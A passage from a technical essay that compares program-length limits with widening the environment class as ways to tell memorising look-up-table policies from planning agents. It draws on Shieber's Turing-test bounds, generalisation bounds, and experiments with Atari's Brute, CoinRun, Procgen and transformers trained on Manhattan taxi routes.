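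Harwood's "hard bound" applies only to tables that meet his definition. A more efficient encoding could be shorter, partly because it could avoid most of the bits that specify the order of the rows, which carries no information. A table with 502 rows works equally well in any of 502! orders, and specifying one of them takes about 3,785 bits, more than a third of the 10,011 bits in the example.

A table can save even more by not storing its inputs. If the inputs come in a standard order, such as 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program can find the 300th answer by going to the 300th place in a list of outputs. Programmers would still call this a look-up table. The stored products of whole numbers up to 100, for instance, need no record of the factors. The number of correct answers that rule out a table in a program of 10,000 bits then rises:

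| Outputs in the tests | Table stores inputs and outputs | Table stores outputs in a standard order |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 502 | 1,003 |
| Two outputs, equally common | 792 | 10,001 |

The second row of figures applies to a policy with two actions. Because repeated outputs get short codes, Harwood advises a tester with little time to choose inputs whose outputs should differ. The tester can't do this in a maze with only left and right turns. For the maze table complete to depth 10, his formula gives about 317,000 bits, whereas a list of turns in a standard order needs only 18,434.

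The formula also leaves out the routine that translates strings into codes. If that routine were unrestricted, it could give every input the same code as its correct output, making the table unnecessary. Harwood answers a related objection by restricting compression to the table's entries, so that it can't generate the program's whole behaviour. This restriction is sensible, but it requires the tester to know which part of the program does what, and the tester can't tell this from the length alone.

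### Short programs with the wrong rule

Harwood acknowledges that a program too short to be a table may still calculate a function other than f that agrees with f on the tested inputs. In the branching maze, one such program follows the goal's address down to depth 10 and always turns left in deeper mazes. It is barely longer than the correct rule, so almost any length limit that allows the rule also allows this program.

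The program acts exactly like a table that is complete to depth 10 and defaults to "left". It is therefore a look-up table policy under Cross's definition, which depends only on behaviour, but not under Harwood's, because it stores no rows. The length cap excludes programs that store long lists of answers, but it can't exclude every policy that behaves like one of those programs.

A short program can build a real table by writing all 18,434 rows into memory when it starts, then consulting them every turn. Excluding it would require a limit on the memory it uses while running. A limit on program length also doesn't limit running time. One of Harwood's commenters describes a program that can check whether an answer is correct but has no method for finding one, so it tries every possible answer in turn. That program may be very short but take longer to run than anyone could wait.

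### Compression and the Turing test

Philosophers had considered limits on size long before Altair. Block discussed the objection that his conversation machine grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and that a definition of intelligence could exclude machines that use such size to avoid thinking. He replied that this definition refers to how a machine produces its answers, so anyone who adopts it already accepts his point that behaviour isn't enough.

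Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, accepted a condition of this kind, proposing that a machine should both pass the test and have a compressed representation of the subject matter. A machine with a separate stored reply for every possible remark would fail the second requirement. They added the word "non-behavioural" to the title of a later version in 1998, which agrees with Block's view that such a requirement is not behavioural.

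*Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposes testing systems by how far they can compress a standard collection of text. The score has to include the length of the decompression program, since otherwise the program could contain the whole collection and restore it from a single bit.

A short program isn't necessarily intelligent either. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) present a fairly simple program that regularly scores close to 100, the supposed human average, on a variety of IQ tests. Few people would say it has average human intelligence, and its weakness is its narrow range rather than its size.

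### Conversations too long for any table

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees with Block that a look-up table machine is conceptually possible and that a test of intelligence needs some condition against memorisation. His condition is that a machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He tries to show that a conversation can reveal whether a machine is compact in this sense.

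Shieber begins by inferring a machine's general ability from a sample of conversations. A table that covers only the conversations in the test needs storage proportional to their number, and Harwood's bound assumes only that much coverage. Shieber instead has the judge choose k conversations at random from all possible ones. If a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it does so in more than three-quarters of the sample is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A table that passes is therefore very likely to cover at least half of all possible conversations, which takes exponential storage.

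The same method would make a length cap much more effective in the branching maze. Suppose a tester picks 100 of the 1,048,576 exits at depth 20 at random, and the policy reaches more than 75 of them. A table that covered fewer than half of the exits would do this less than once in 500 attempts. After only 100 runs, the tester can be fairly confident that any table in the program has more than half a million rows. But the tester must choose the tests at random and keep them secret. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which the judge keeps to topics that the machine has been programmed to handle. The transcript may convince an outside observer, but it is not evidence of the machine's general ability.

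A large enough machine could still have exponential storage. Shieber addresses this by estimating how much information the universe can hold. At one bit per cube with sides of about 10^−35 metres, the smallest volume that physicists recognise, the accessible universe has room for fewer than 10^184 bits. He rounds this up to 10^200, which is about 2^670. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the number of likely texts doubles with each character and reaches that limit after about 670 characters, or less than a minute of spoken conversation. Even if the universe held 10^1200 bits, 4,000 characters would be enough to reach the limit, which is under five minutes of conversation.

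Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) accounts for the time a machine needs to fetch its answers. Signals travel no faster than light, so a machine as large as the universe could not fetch answers from distant storage in time. With this restriction, the longest test that a memorising machine could pass lasts 26.9 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre could pass a test of up to 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

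Pruss (2024) proposes a much tighter limit of about ten times the memory of a human being. If human memory held 10^16 bits, the limit would be 10^17 bits, and a complete table would run out after about 56 characters. Humans fit under this cap, so it can't be too low for every thinking system, which is the property Altair asks for.

### Physical limits and conceptual claims

Shieber quotes Block's reply to arguments from physics, which was that nothing in contemporary physics ruled out infinitely divisible matter in some part of the universe, and that the machine's tapes might then fit inside a human head. Shieber counters with the holographic principle, under which a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

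Even if Shieber is right about the physics, Block's conceptual argument is unaffected. If no forger could perfectly copy a certain banknote, inspecting a note would reliably show whether it was genuine, but its origin would still be what made it genuine. Similarly, a long conversation may be excellent evidence that a machine hasn't memorised its replies without being what intelligence consists of. Shieber claims only that the conversation is such evidence. He leaves open whether a machine that passes without memorising is intelligent, since some other argument might show that it isn't.

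For the same reason, physics can't supply the limit on program length in a theorem about all possible policies, so the limit has to be a premise. An engineer can usually measure an actual machine's program and memory directly, and a limit based on those measurements will be far below 10^200 bits.

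## The two filters compared

The two filters require different evidence and exclude different sets of policies. An engineer can set a length limit only if they can measure the machine's program, but they can widen the environment class even if all they can do is send the machine inputs and watch its actions.

### What the tester has to observe

To apply a length limit, the tester needs the program and a programming language chosen in advance. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a given behaviour, but an upper bound on its length is often enough. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the size of a neural network's stored file as this bound. If the file is within the limit, the shortest program must be too, but a file over the limit might still fit with better compression.

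The choice of language matters more if the tester also limits running time and memory. *From SLT to AIT*, an essay that compares learning in neural networks with learning over programs, points out that running a program through an interpreter takes extra time and memory as well as extra bits. A program that meets all three limits in one language may therefore exceed them in another.

A robustness test needs only behaviour, but it needs an endless series of environments. A policy's lead over its default may be large after a finite run and still stop growing at the next depth, as a table's does. A finite run can also make a policy look like a table when it isn't one. For example, a policy might follow the goal's address down to depth 10, turn left everywhere from depth 11 to depth 20, and then follow the address again. A test that stopped at depth 20 couldn't distinguish this policy from a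 table that had run out of rows.

A tester who has the program can sometimes replace the endless test with a proof. For example, reading the rule "at the j-th junction, take the turn that the j-th letter gives" is enough to see that it works at every depth. But no procedure can find such a proof for every program, and the tester needs access to the program, just as they would to set a length limit.

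### Seven policies and two filters

Suppose the length limit is one million bits and the shortest planner is exactly that long. A policy passes the widening filter if its lead over every default policy grows without bound. The environments are the branching mazes unless others are named in the table. The lengths of the short rules are rough guesses.

| Policy | Length in bits | Length limit | Widening |
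|---|---|---|---|
| Table complete to depth 3 | 34 | Passes | Fails: lead stops at 11 |
| Table complete to depth 20 | 40 million | Fails | Fails: lead stops at 2,097,130 |
| Always left | Under 1,000 | Passes | Fails: no lead |
| Remainder of a number, then a short table | 1,000 | Passes | Passes in the numbered rooms, fails in the maze with left turns at square-numbered junctions |
| Wall-following rule | 1,000 | Passes | Passes in loop-free mazes, fails in mazes with ring-shaped corridors |
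| Neural network that follows the address | 16 billion | Fails | Passes if it does so at every depth |
| Compact planner | 1 million | Passes | Passes |

The small table uses only 34 bits, so it passes the million-bit length limit, which has to leave room for a planner. Widening the class to depth 4 rules the table out, because it reaches only one of the 16 added goals. But if the world contains only the first three mazes, there are only 14 goals and no others to add, so neither filter excludes the table.

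"Always left" has one of the shortest possible programs, so a length limit that excluded it would exclude almost everything else. A minimum score would exclude it in the mazes. The widening filter excludes it in every environment, because its lead over itself is always zero. But when the default happens to be right, the filter also excludes policies it should keep. If the goal is always behind the left door, a planner that works this out afresh in every room scores the same as "always left", so the filter excludes the planner too.

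The neural network fails the length limit because the limit counts every stored bit, including those that don't affect its behaviour. Suppose the network has a billion 16-bit parameters and has learned to follow the goal's address, a rule that would fit in about 1,000 bits. The tester still has some reason to worry about the network's size, because sixteen billion bits have room for a table complete to depth 28. The tester therefore can't tell from a perfect score down to that depth whether the network contains the rule or the table.

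The remainder policy and the wall-following rule are shorter than any planner, so any length limit that allows planners also allows them. Only widening the class of environments can exclude them, and only if the tester adds environments where their shortcuts fail.

### From program length to scores on new draws

Although the filters disagree about individual policies, program length is mathematically related to performance in new environments. A policy that has a short program and does well in many randomly drawn environments will probably do well in others drawn the same way.

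Suppose a tester draws m environments independently from a fixed distribution, and every score lies between 0 and 1. Take a single policy chosen before the draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the policy's average score in these m environments exceeds its true average by t or more is at most

e^(−2mt²).

In practice, developers usually choose a policy because it did well in those m environments, and with enough candidates, some will do well by luck. There are at most 2^ℓ policies with programs of ℓ bits. The probability that any of them exceeds its true average by t or more is therefore at most 2^ℓ · e^(−2mt²). If we set this equal to a small probability δ and solve for t, we get

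t = √((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every ℓ-bit policy's average score on new draws is at most t below its average in the test. For ℓ = 10,000, a million test environments and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.06.

This assumes that the tester fixes ℓ in advance. Otherwise, the tester can use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, and give each program a share of δ that halves with every extra bit. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that rewriting a program in such a code adds at most 2 log₂ℓ + 1 bits. For a 10,000-bit program, that is about 28 bits, which makes almost no difference to t.

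In the maze of depth 20, suppose a 10,000-bit policy reaches all of 100,000 randomly drawn exits. Here t is about 0.19, so the tester can be 95% confident that the policy reaches at least 81% of the maze's exits. That is more than 850,000 exits, most of which the tester never tried. A table covering that many exits would need far more than 10,000 bits.

The bound also applies to tables. Suppose the tester draws mazes with the earlier weights, so that depth k has probability 1/2^k, and picks each goal at random. The table complete to depth 10 will do about as well in the next million mazes as in the last million, because only one maze in 1,024 is deeper than 10. If the tester then switches to mazes of depth 20, the table's average falls to about one in a million. This doesn't contradict the bound, which covers new draws from the same distribution, not a wider class of mazes.

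*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) uses a similar bound for robots. The bound depends on how far the chosen distribution over policies has moved from one fixed before training, rather than on program length. Using 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, they guaranteed that a small drone would avoid collisions in at least 88.6% of new courses on average. The real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

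The basic guarantee assumes that the new courses come from the same distribution as the old ones. An extended version allows the distributions to differ by a limited amount, using measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes environments that had probability zero under the old one. If the training distribution only included mazes of depth 10 or less, the extended guarantee with this measure doesn't cover a new distribution that includes mazes of depth 11.

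*From SLT to AIT* derives an error bound that holds even when the distribution changes. The learner combines the predictions of many programs, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Its total error over the whole sequence exceeds that of any one program by at most that program's length, with error and length both measured in bits. If a 10,000-bit program predicts well throughout, the learner's error over a million predictions exceeds the program's by an average of at most 0.01 bits per prediction.

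This comes closer to a guarantee for a widened class, but all of the extra error may occur just after the change. The learner can also recover only if it receives the correct answers. A policy that has stopped learning, such as a finished table, has no such guarantee.

### Description length and neural networks

For the network of 16 billion bits, t is below 1 only if the tester draws more than 5.5 billion environments. With fewer draws, the bound would be true of any policy. Wilson proposes compressing the network first. He argues that large trained networks compress well and can even take up less memory after compression than trained networks with fewer parameters. He reports that such bounds can guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6% for a network that classifies small photographs and has millions of parameters.

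Wilson uses these bounds to argue that no new theory is needed to explain why networks with more parameters than training examples succeed. Any hypothesis that fits the data and has a short enough description will do well on new data of the same kind, no matter how many other hypotheses the network could have represented.

*Simple versus Short* argues that simplicity is not just a matter of length. A Bayesian learner starts with weights on all possible parameter settings and adjusts them as data arrive. It gives more weight to a solution when more of the nearby settings work almost as well. The essay's example is a machine that occasionally misreads a symbol of its program. Some programs still produce the right output after a misreading, so more of the slightly faulty versions around them fit the data. Of two equally long programs with the same output, the learner therefore gives more weight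 to the one that tolerates errors. The essay acknowledges that it is unknown whether the training of actual neural networks has this preference.

The essay also warns that the classical theory of description length does not apply to neural networks, because it assumes that every parameter setting gives a different behaviour. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, have since extended the theory to networks. They count the bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to keep the loss, a measure of the network's error, within ε of its minimum. If there are two parameters and both matter, this takes roughly log₂(1/ε) bits. If one of them makes no difference, it takes half as many. For ε = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits or 5. More generally, the number of bits is roughly

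λ · log₂(1/ε),

where λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of good enough parameter settings shrinks as ε falls. It is half the number of parameters if all of them matter in the ordinary way, and less in a typical neural network.

Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of λ with how well language models compress. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was almost linear over much of training. This supports λ as a measure of description length, but the estimates depend on the estimation method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

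Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe an open debate over whether arguments from simplicity still work for networks with more parameters than they need. Researchers also disagree about whether to measure how far a network's parameters compress or how far its internal representations compress its inputs.

Yang and colleagues propose a measure based on the training process. They train a network on part of the data, record its error on the next part before training on that part too, and continue until they have used all the data. They then subtract the finished network's error on the same data. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, they prove that the expected difference is an upper bound on one version of the network's description length. In two datasets of small images, the measure correlated above 0.9 with the gap between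 the network's errors on training data and on new data. To use it as a filter, a tester would have to repeat the training, which requires more access than just having a copy of the finished network.

It is also unclear whether a policy with a short program has a short description as a neural network. *From SLT to AIT* conjectures that this might hold for some kinds of network but says it is probably false for networks in general. A limit on parameters, as in the theorem Altair hopes for, might therefore exclude different policies than a limit on lines of code.

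### Altair's limit statement

The lower bound on agent structure that Altair hopes to find depends on the length of the run, t, the largest permitted regret, r, and the length of the longest permitted program, n. With agent structure measured from 0 to 1, the bound has the form

1 − e(t, r, n).

Altair would most like to prove that, for every fixed n, e falls to zero as the run length t grows without limit and the regret r shrinks to zero. (Altair's formula has the regret growing to infinity, which must be a slip.) Altair also considers weaker versions in which only t grows or only r shrinks, and warns that the combined limit might depend on how t and r change together.

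In the branching maze, the result depends on whether n stays fixed or grows with the test. Let t be the greatest depth in the test. With n fixed at a million bits, the complete table no longer fits once the test reaches depth 16. If the tester instead raises n with the depth, to (t − 1)·2^(t+1) + 2 bits plus enough for a look-up routine, a complete table always fits and has zero regret. If tables have no agent structure, e then stays at 1 however long the test becomes.

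Even with n fixed, the statement is false for this maze if n is large enough to allow the rule that follows the goal's address. The rule has zero regret at every depth and very little agent structure. It is also a counterexample to another possible theorem that Altair lists, that the only policy with optimal performance has agent structure. Either theorem could hold only for an environment class in which simple rules like this one fail.

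Altair also suggested letting the environment class grow, but simply replacing n with class size doesn't work. For any finite class, some finite table comes close to zero regret, so e stays at 1 for every class size. Cross's theorem avoids this by fixing the policy before the class grows. Widening the class can therefore replace the length limit in a theorem about how one policy's score grows, but not in a theorem about every policy that passes a test of a given size.

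### Length and widening together

With both filters, a tester can exclude every stored table after a finite test. A table's lead can't exceed its number of rows (Cross's bound), so if each row takes at least one bit, a program of a million bits can't contain a table with a lead of more than a million. In the branching maze, a perfect policy's lead passes a million at depth 19. A tester can therefore stop at that depth if the policy has scored perfectly so far and its program is no longer than a million bits.

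Excluding short programs that act like tables is harder. One such program follows the goal's address down to depth 10^100 and always turns left in deeper mazes. There are finitely many programs of at most n bits, so for each n there is some depth beyond which none of the programs that act like tables does better than its default behavior. But no general method can calculate that depth.

To see why, consider a policy with a second program inside it. In a maze of depth k, the policy runs the second program for k steps. If the program has not stopped by then, the policy follows the goal's address, and otherwise it always turns left. The policy acts like a table exactly when the second program eventually stops. If we could calculate the required depth for every n, we could run the second program for that many steps and know whether it would ever stop. This would solve the halting problem, and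 Turing proved that no general method can.

A combined filter would therefore exclude stored tables of every size, default policies, and short programs whose rules fail somewhere in the tested range. It would also exclude the large neural network, but only because it exceeds the length limit. It would still allow the rule that follows the goal's address in the branching maze, and it would allow the wall-following rule if none of the mazes had loops.

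To avoid excluding the network, the tester can use the network's length to decide how far to widen the class, instead of setting a limit on length. At one bit per row, a network of 16 billion bits has room for at most 16 billion rows. The maze of depth 40 has about 1.1 trillion exits, so a table of that size could cover at most about 1.5% of them. If the tester secretly picks three exits at random and the network reaches all three, the chance that such a table would have done the same is about three in a million. However, these three runs would not exclude a short rule that fails at depth 41.

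## Experiments with policies that memorise

Researchers have widened the environment class for many real policies, mostly in video games and on street maps. These policies are usually trained neural networks, which are not literally tables because each parameter can affect the network's actions in many situations. One algorithm from the 2010s was much closer to a table, because it stored sequences of actions that had earned high scores in Atari games and replayed them.

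### Stored action sequences in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games on which researchers compare learning algorithms. In its original version, almost every game was deterministic. A game always started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

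*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits determinism. The Brute keeps a tree of the sequences of actions and screens it has been through, along with the rewards it received. In a deterministic game, it has to try an action only once after a given sequence to know what follows. It works backwards through the tree to find the best sequence so far and replays it, occasionally taking a random action in search of a better one. The branches are as independent as the rows of a table, so what the Brute learns in one doesn't help it in another. In an earlier evaluation that the paper cites, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

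To expose such methods, they introduced "sticky actions". At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. If a stored sequence changes action 20 times, all 20 changes take effect on time in only about one run in 315. A late action can change the screen and so produce a new history, and the number of histories the Brute would have to store grows very quickly.

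The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from recent screens. The figures are average scores after 50 million frames of play.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
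| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, the two games in which it had beaten DQN. DQN never lost more than 11%. The Freeway result is uninformative because the Brute had hardly scored there to begin with.

The Brute's case differs slightly from Cross's theorem, in which the table is complete before the environment grows. The Brute learned with sticky actions switched on, and it kept averages of what followed each action. It failed because it could not fill in its tree fast enough once every sequence of actions could lead to many different histories.

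Random starting positions are much less effective. One common method starts each game with a random number of "do nothing" moves, up to some maximum. The Brute then needs only one stored sequence for each possible start. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this change, and that in Freeway the delay has no effect. Random starts add only a finite number of environments to the class, so a larger table can cover them.

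Sticky actions soon became standard. *Dopamine* (2018) introduced a software framework for reinforcement learning research that uses them by default. They typically lowered scores in its experiments, but Rainbow still outperformed the older DQN algorithm.

### New levels for trained networks

Sticky actions are less effective against networks that memorise. Zhang, Vinyals and others found in 2018 that agents could memorise particular mazes, and that sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent this. A network that tolerates small disturbances on its training levels can still fail on new ones.

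To measure how well agents generalise, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built a game called CoinRun, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the right without touching an obstacle. A program generates each level from one of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) numbers. The experimenters trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, then tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. They gave each agent the same amount of practice and repeated everything five times.

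| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels solved | Smaller network, new levels solved | Larger network, training levels solved | Larger network, new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

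When trained on 100 CoinRun levels, the larger network solved almost all of them but only two-thirds of the new ones. A policy that had only memorised its training levels would solve far fewer new ones, unless some simple habit is enough for the easier levels. That is possible, because CoinRun levels vary widely in difficulty.

With 16,000 training levels, the gap nearly disappears. Those are fewer than four in every million levels the generator can produce, so stored solutions can explain almost none of the agent's success on new levels.

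This still doesn't show that the agent models or plans anything. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents in random mazes, where success on new mazes rose from 68.1% after training on 1,000 mazes to 99.1% after training on 128,000. That success rules out memorised routes, but a robot that kept to the left wall would also reach the goal, provided it did so within the limit of 500 moves. Wall-following works here because Kruskal's algorithm, which generated the mazes, joins cells without making loops.

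*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

One of the Procgen experiments recreates the conditions that favoured the Brute. The agent plays the same levels in the same order every time, moves on only when it completes a level, and goes back to the first level if it fails. After training, most agents were competent at the first several levels, but tests on random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Their rising scores on the fixed sequence had mostly reflected progress on a few levels.

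Procgen became a common test of generalisation. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition built on it and claims that no earlier competition had directly isolated generalisation across such a broad set of generated tasks.

### More levels or a simpler network

Adding training levels makes memorisation harder. The alternative is to penalise complexity, as a limit on program length does. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is regularisation, a family of training methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. An L2 penalty, for example, penalises large parameters, and dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, but neither measures program length.

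Cobbe and colleagues tried both in CoinRun with 500 training levels. Each noticeably reduced the gap in success between training levels and new ones, the L2 penalty more than dropout. Covering random patches of the screen also helped, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Combining several methods worked only slightly better than the best one alone. The paper shows these results in graphs without exact figures, so a precise comparison is difficult. However, for the same network without these methods, going from 500 training levels to 4,000 raised success on new levels from 80.3% to 95.9%.

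With 500 training levels, two ways of adding randomness improved performance on new levels more than any other method. In one, the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In the other, the agent was rewarded during training for being less predictable. However, these agents also trained for twice as long as most of the others. Replacing actions at random is closely related to sticky actions, and it widens the class of environments by leading the agent into histories that it would not otherwise encounter.

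The experiments also show a problem with using a network's raw size as its description length. The larger CoinRun network did better on new levels than the smaller one with every training set of 500 levels or more, but its design was also different, so size may not be the reason. In Procgen, however, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in a single design, which multiplies the parameters by about four and sixteen. The larger versions generalised significantly better, so a cap on parameters would have excluded the better policies. This doesn't count against a limit on compressed length, because neither experiment measured how far the trained networks compress.

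### Detours in Manhattan

A policy can also do well in new environments as long as nothing unusual happens. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route lists an origin, a destination and then the turns in order, and the model learns to predict the next turn.

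One model learned from 2.9 million shortest paths. It produced a valid route for 99% of the origin-destination pairs it had not seen, and 97% of its routes for these pairs were the shortest possible. It can't have looked these routes up, because they weren't in its training data.

The experimenters then imposed detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a different legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. A second model had trained on 91 million random walks, which wander through the city instead of taking the shortest path.

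| Probability of a random detour at each turn | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The fall to 69% suggests that the model failed on nearly every route with even one detour. The shortest paths in the training data average about 38 turns. If the test routes are similar, a detour probability of 1% per turn leaves about 68% of them with no detour, which nearly matches the model's success rate. The model was trained only on shortest paths, so a single detour produced a kind of history that was absent from its training data. The second model was trained on random walks, which contained many such histories. But it was also much larger and had far more training data, so the type of route may not explain the whole difference.

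Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model treats different histories alike when it should. When two routes to the same destination reach the same intersection, the same continuations are valid after both. A table has separate rows for the two histories and nothing to connect them, whereas a policy that tracks its position can treat them as one. A model that always allows the same continuations after both routes scores 1 on the test. The model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

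They gave a similar test to language models. The puzzles concern three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often differed in which further clues it accepted after each set. It scored 0.21 on this second test, and the other seven models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. Three people can sit in only six ways, so clues can leave open at most 63 different sets of arrangements, and a table could easily cover them all. Correct solutions to such small puzzles therefore can't exclude memorisation. Low scores on the second test don't establish memorisation either, because a model may keep track of the arrangements and still react to the wording of a clue. All eight models are from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones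 have since replaced them.

### What caused the failures

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their taxi models, including the one trained on random walks, were very far from recovering the street map. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports better results for random walks, using models that went through the same data six times instead of once. With a random detour at 75% of turns, an ordinary transformer completed 85% of its routes, compared with 74% in the original study. Two models that also learned to predict further ahead completed 95%. One of them scored 0.64 on the test with two routes to the same intersection, no better than the ordinary transformer's 0.65. So a model can get much better at recovering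 from detours without becoming more consistent across routes to the same intersection.

Training on shortest paths remains a problem. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) repeats that experiment with detours at 1% of turns. The ordinary transformer again completed 69% of its routes, and the best of four models that learned to predict several turns at once completed 73%. If these routes also have about 38 turns, even the best model failed after most detours.

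In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the original models. The one trained on random walks had a distinct pattern of internal activity for nearly every intersection. From these patterns, they could tell where the taxi was with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. The model also used the patterns to choose its turns. To test this, they took cases in which the taxi was one move from its destination and replaced the pattern for its actual position with the pattern for a different intersection that was also one move away. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model made the turn that would have been correct from the substituted position in more than half of the trials.

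The model therefore had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and the signal for the current one weakens late in a long route when the destination is still far away, as happens on detours. The pattern for another intersection can then dominate, and the model makes a turn that is illegal at the taxi's actual position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after each turn, success on their hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Some of the failures clearly had another cause, but the experiment shows that a policy can fail in a wider class of environments for reasons other than memorisation.

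The model trained on shortest paths looks quite different inside. Beckmann and colleagues could locate the taxi with 90% accuracy at only 12.7% of intersections, and the model never completed a route in the detour test. (Vafa and colleagues, using a different method, had located the taxi correctly in 91% of cases, so the result depends heavily on the measure.) But this model was not a table either, because it had an internal signal for the direction of the destination, and when the experimenters changed that signal, the taxi changed course. A policy that heads roughly towards its destination but tracks its location poorly would produce good routes until something pushed it off course.

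### Longer tracks and larger grids

Failures in new environments have also influenced the debate over how best to represent a policy. Several studies had found that programmatic policies, short programs written in a specially designed language, generalise better to unfamiliar environments than neural networks. That would support limiting program length. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined those results in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and found that the networks could often generalise just as well after simple changes to their training.

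In a car-racing simulator, neural networks had driven faster than the programs on their training tracks but crashed on new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks drove too fast, so they halved the reward for speed. Of 30 networks trained on one track, 13 learned to complete it, and about three-quarters of those also completed a new track on which all the earlier networks had crashed. On a second training track, only four of 15 networks learned the course, but all four completed two new ones. The earlier networks had crashed at least partly because they drove too fast for sharper bends, which a test on new tracks alone would not have revealed.

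Another comparison used Karel, a simple robot that moves around a grid. Networks that received the whole grid as input learned to solve small mazes perfectly but failed completely on 100-by-100 grids. Networks that received only the local observations available to the programs, plus their own last action, solved both sizes perfectly. They did equally well in three of the other four tasks. In the fifth, which involves collecting markers from the whole grid, their average score fell from 0.59 on small grids to 0.04 on large ones, and the programs' average fell from 0.45 to zero.

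The larger grids were a weaker test for the networks with local observations. A robot that can only tell whether nearby squares are clear and whether it is on a marker receives the same few observations in a grid of any size. A small table with one row for each combination of observation and last action could therefore work in every grid, like the wall-following rule, so success in an unseen grid is not evidence that these networks plan.

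Rajabpour and colleagues leave open the possibility that programs have an advantage. They want tests that require something that is hard for neural networks to learn, such as using a stack or a queue as memory. Larger versions of the same grid don't require this if the robot can solve them by reacting to what is next to it.

### New rules as well as new levels

In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a paper on AI agents that use software tools, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have mostly given agents more experience or more tasks under fixed rules, and that performance often collapses when the rules change. They propose generating large numbers of environments that differ in the available actions, the effects of those actions, what the agent observes or the feedback it receives.

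By this standard, most of the experiments above widened the class only modestly. New CoinRun levels have different layouts, but the character moves and dies in the same way, so new levels are closer to new tasks than to new rules. Sticky actions do change a rule, because the same button no longer always has the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues also define a distance between two environments for an agent. They run each policy from a set of probes in both environments for H steps and compare the probabilities of the resulting records of observations, actions and feedback. The distance is the largest difference that any probe produces. If it is zero, the environments count as the same for the agent, even if their code differs.

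This distance measures whether an agent could notice a difference between environments, but not whether it would have to act differently. Copies of the depth-3 maze that differ only beyond the exits therefore count as one environment, while copies with different serial numbers inside count as different, even though a policy can ignore the numbers.
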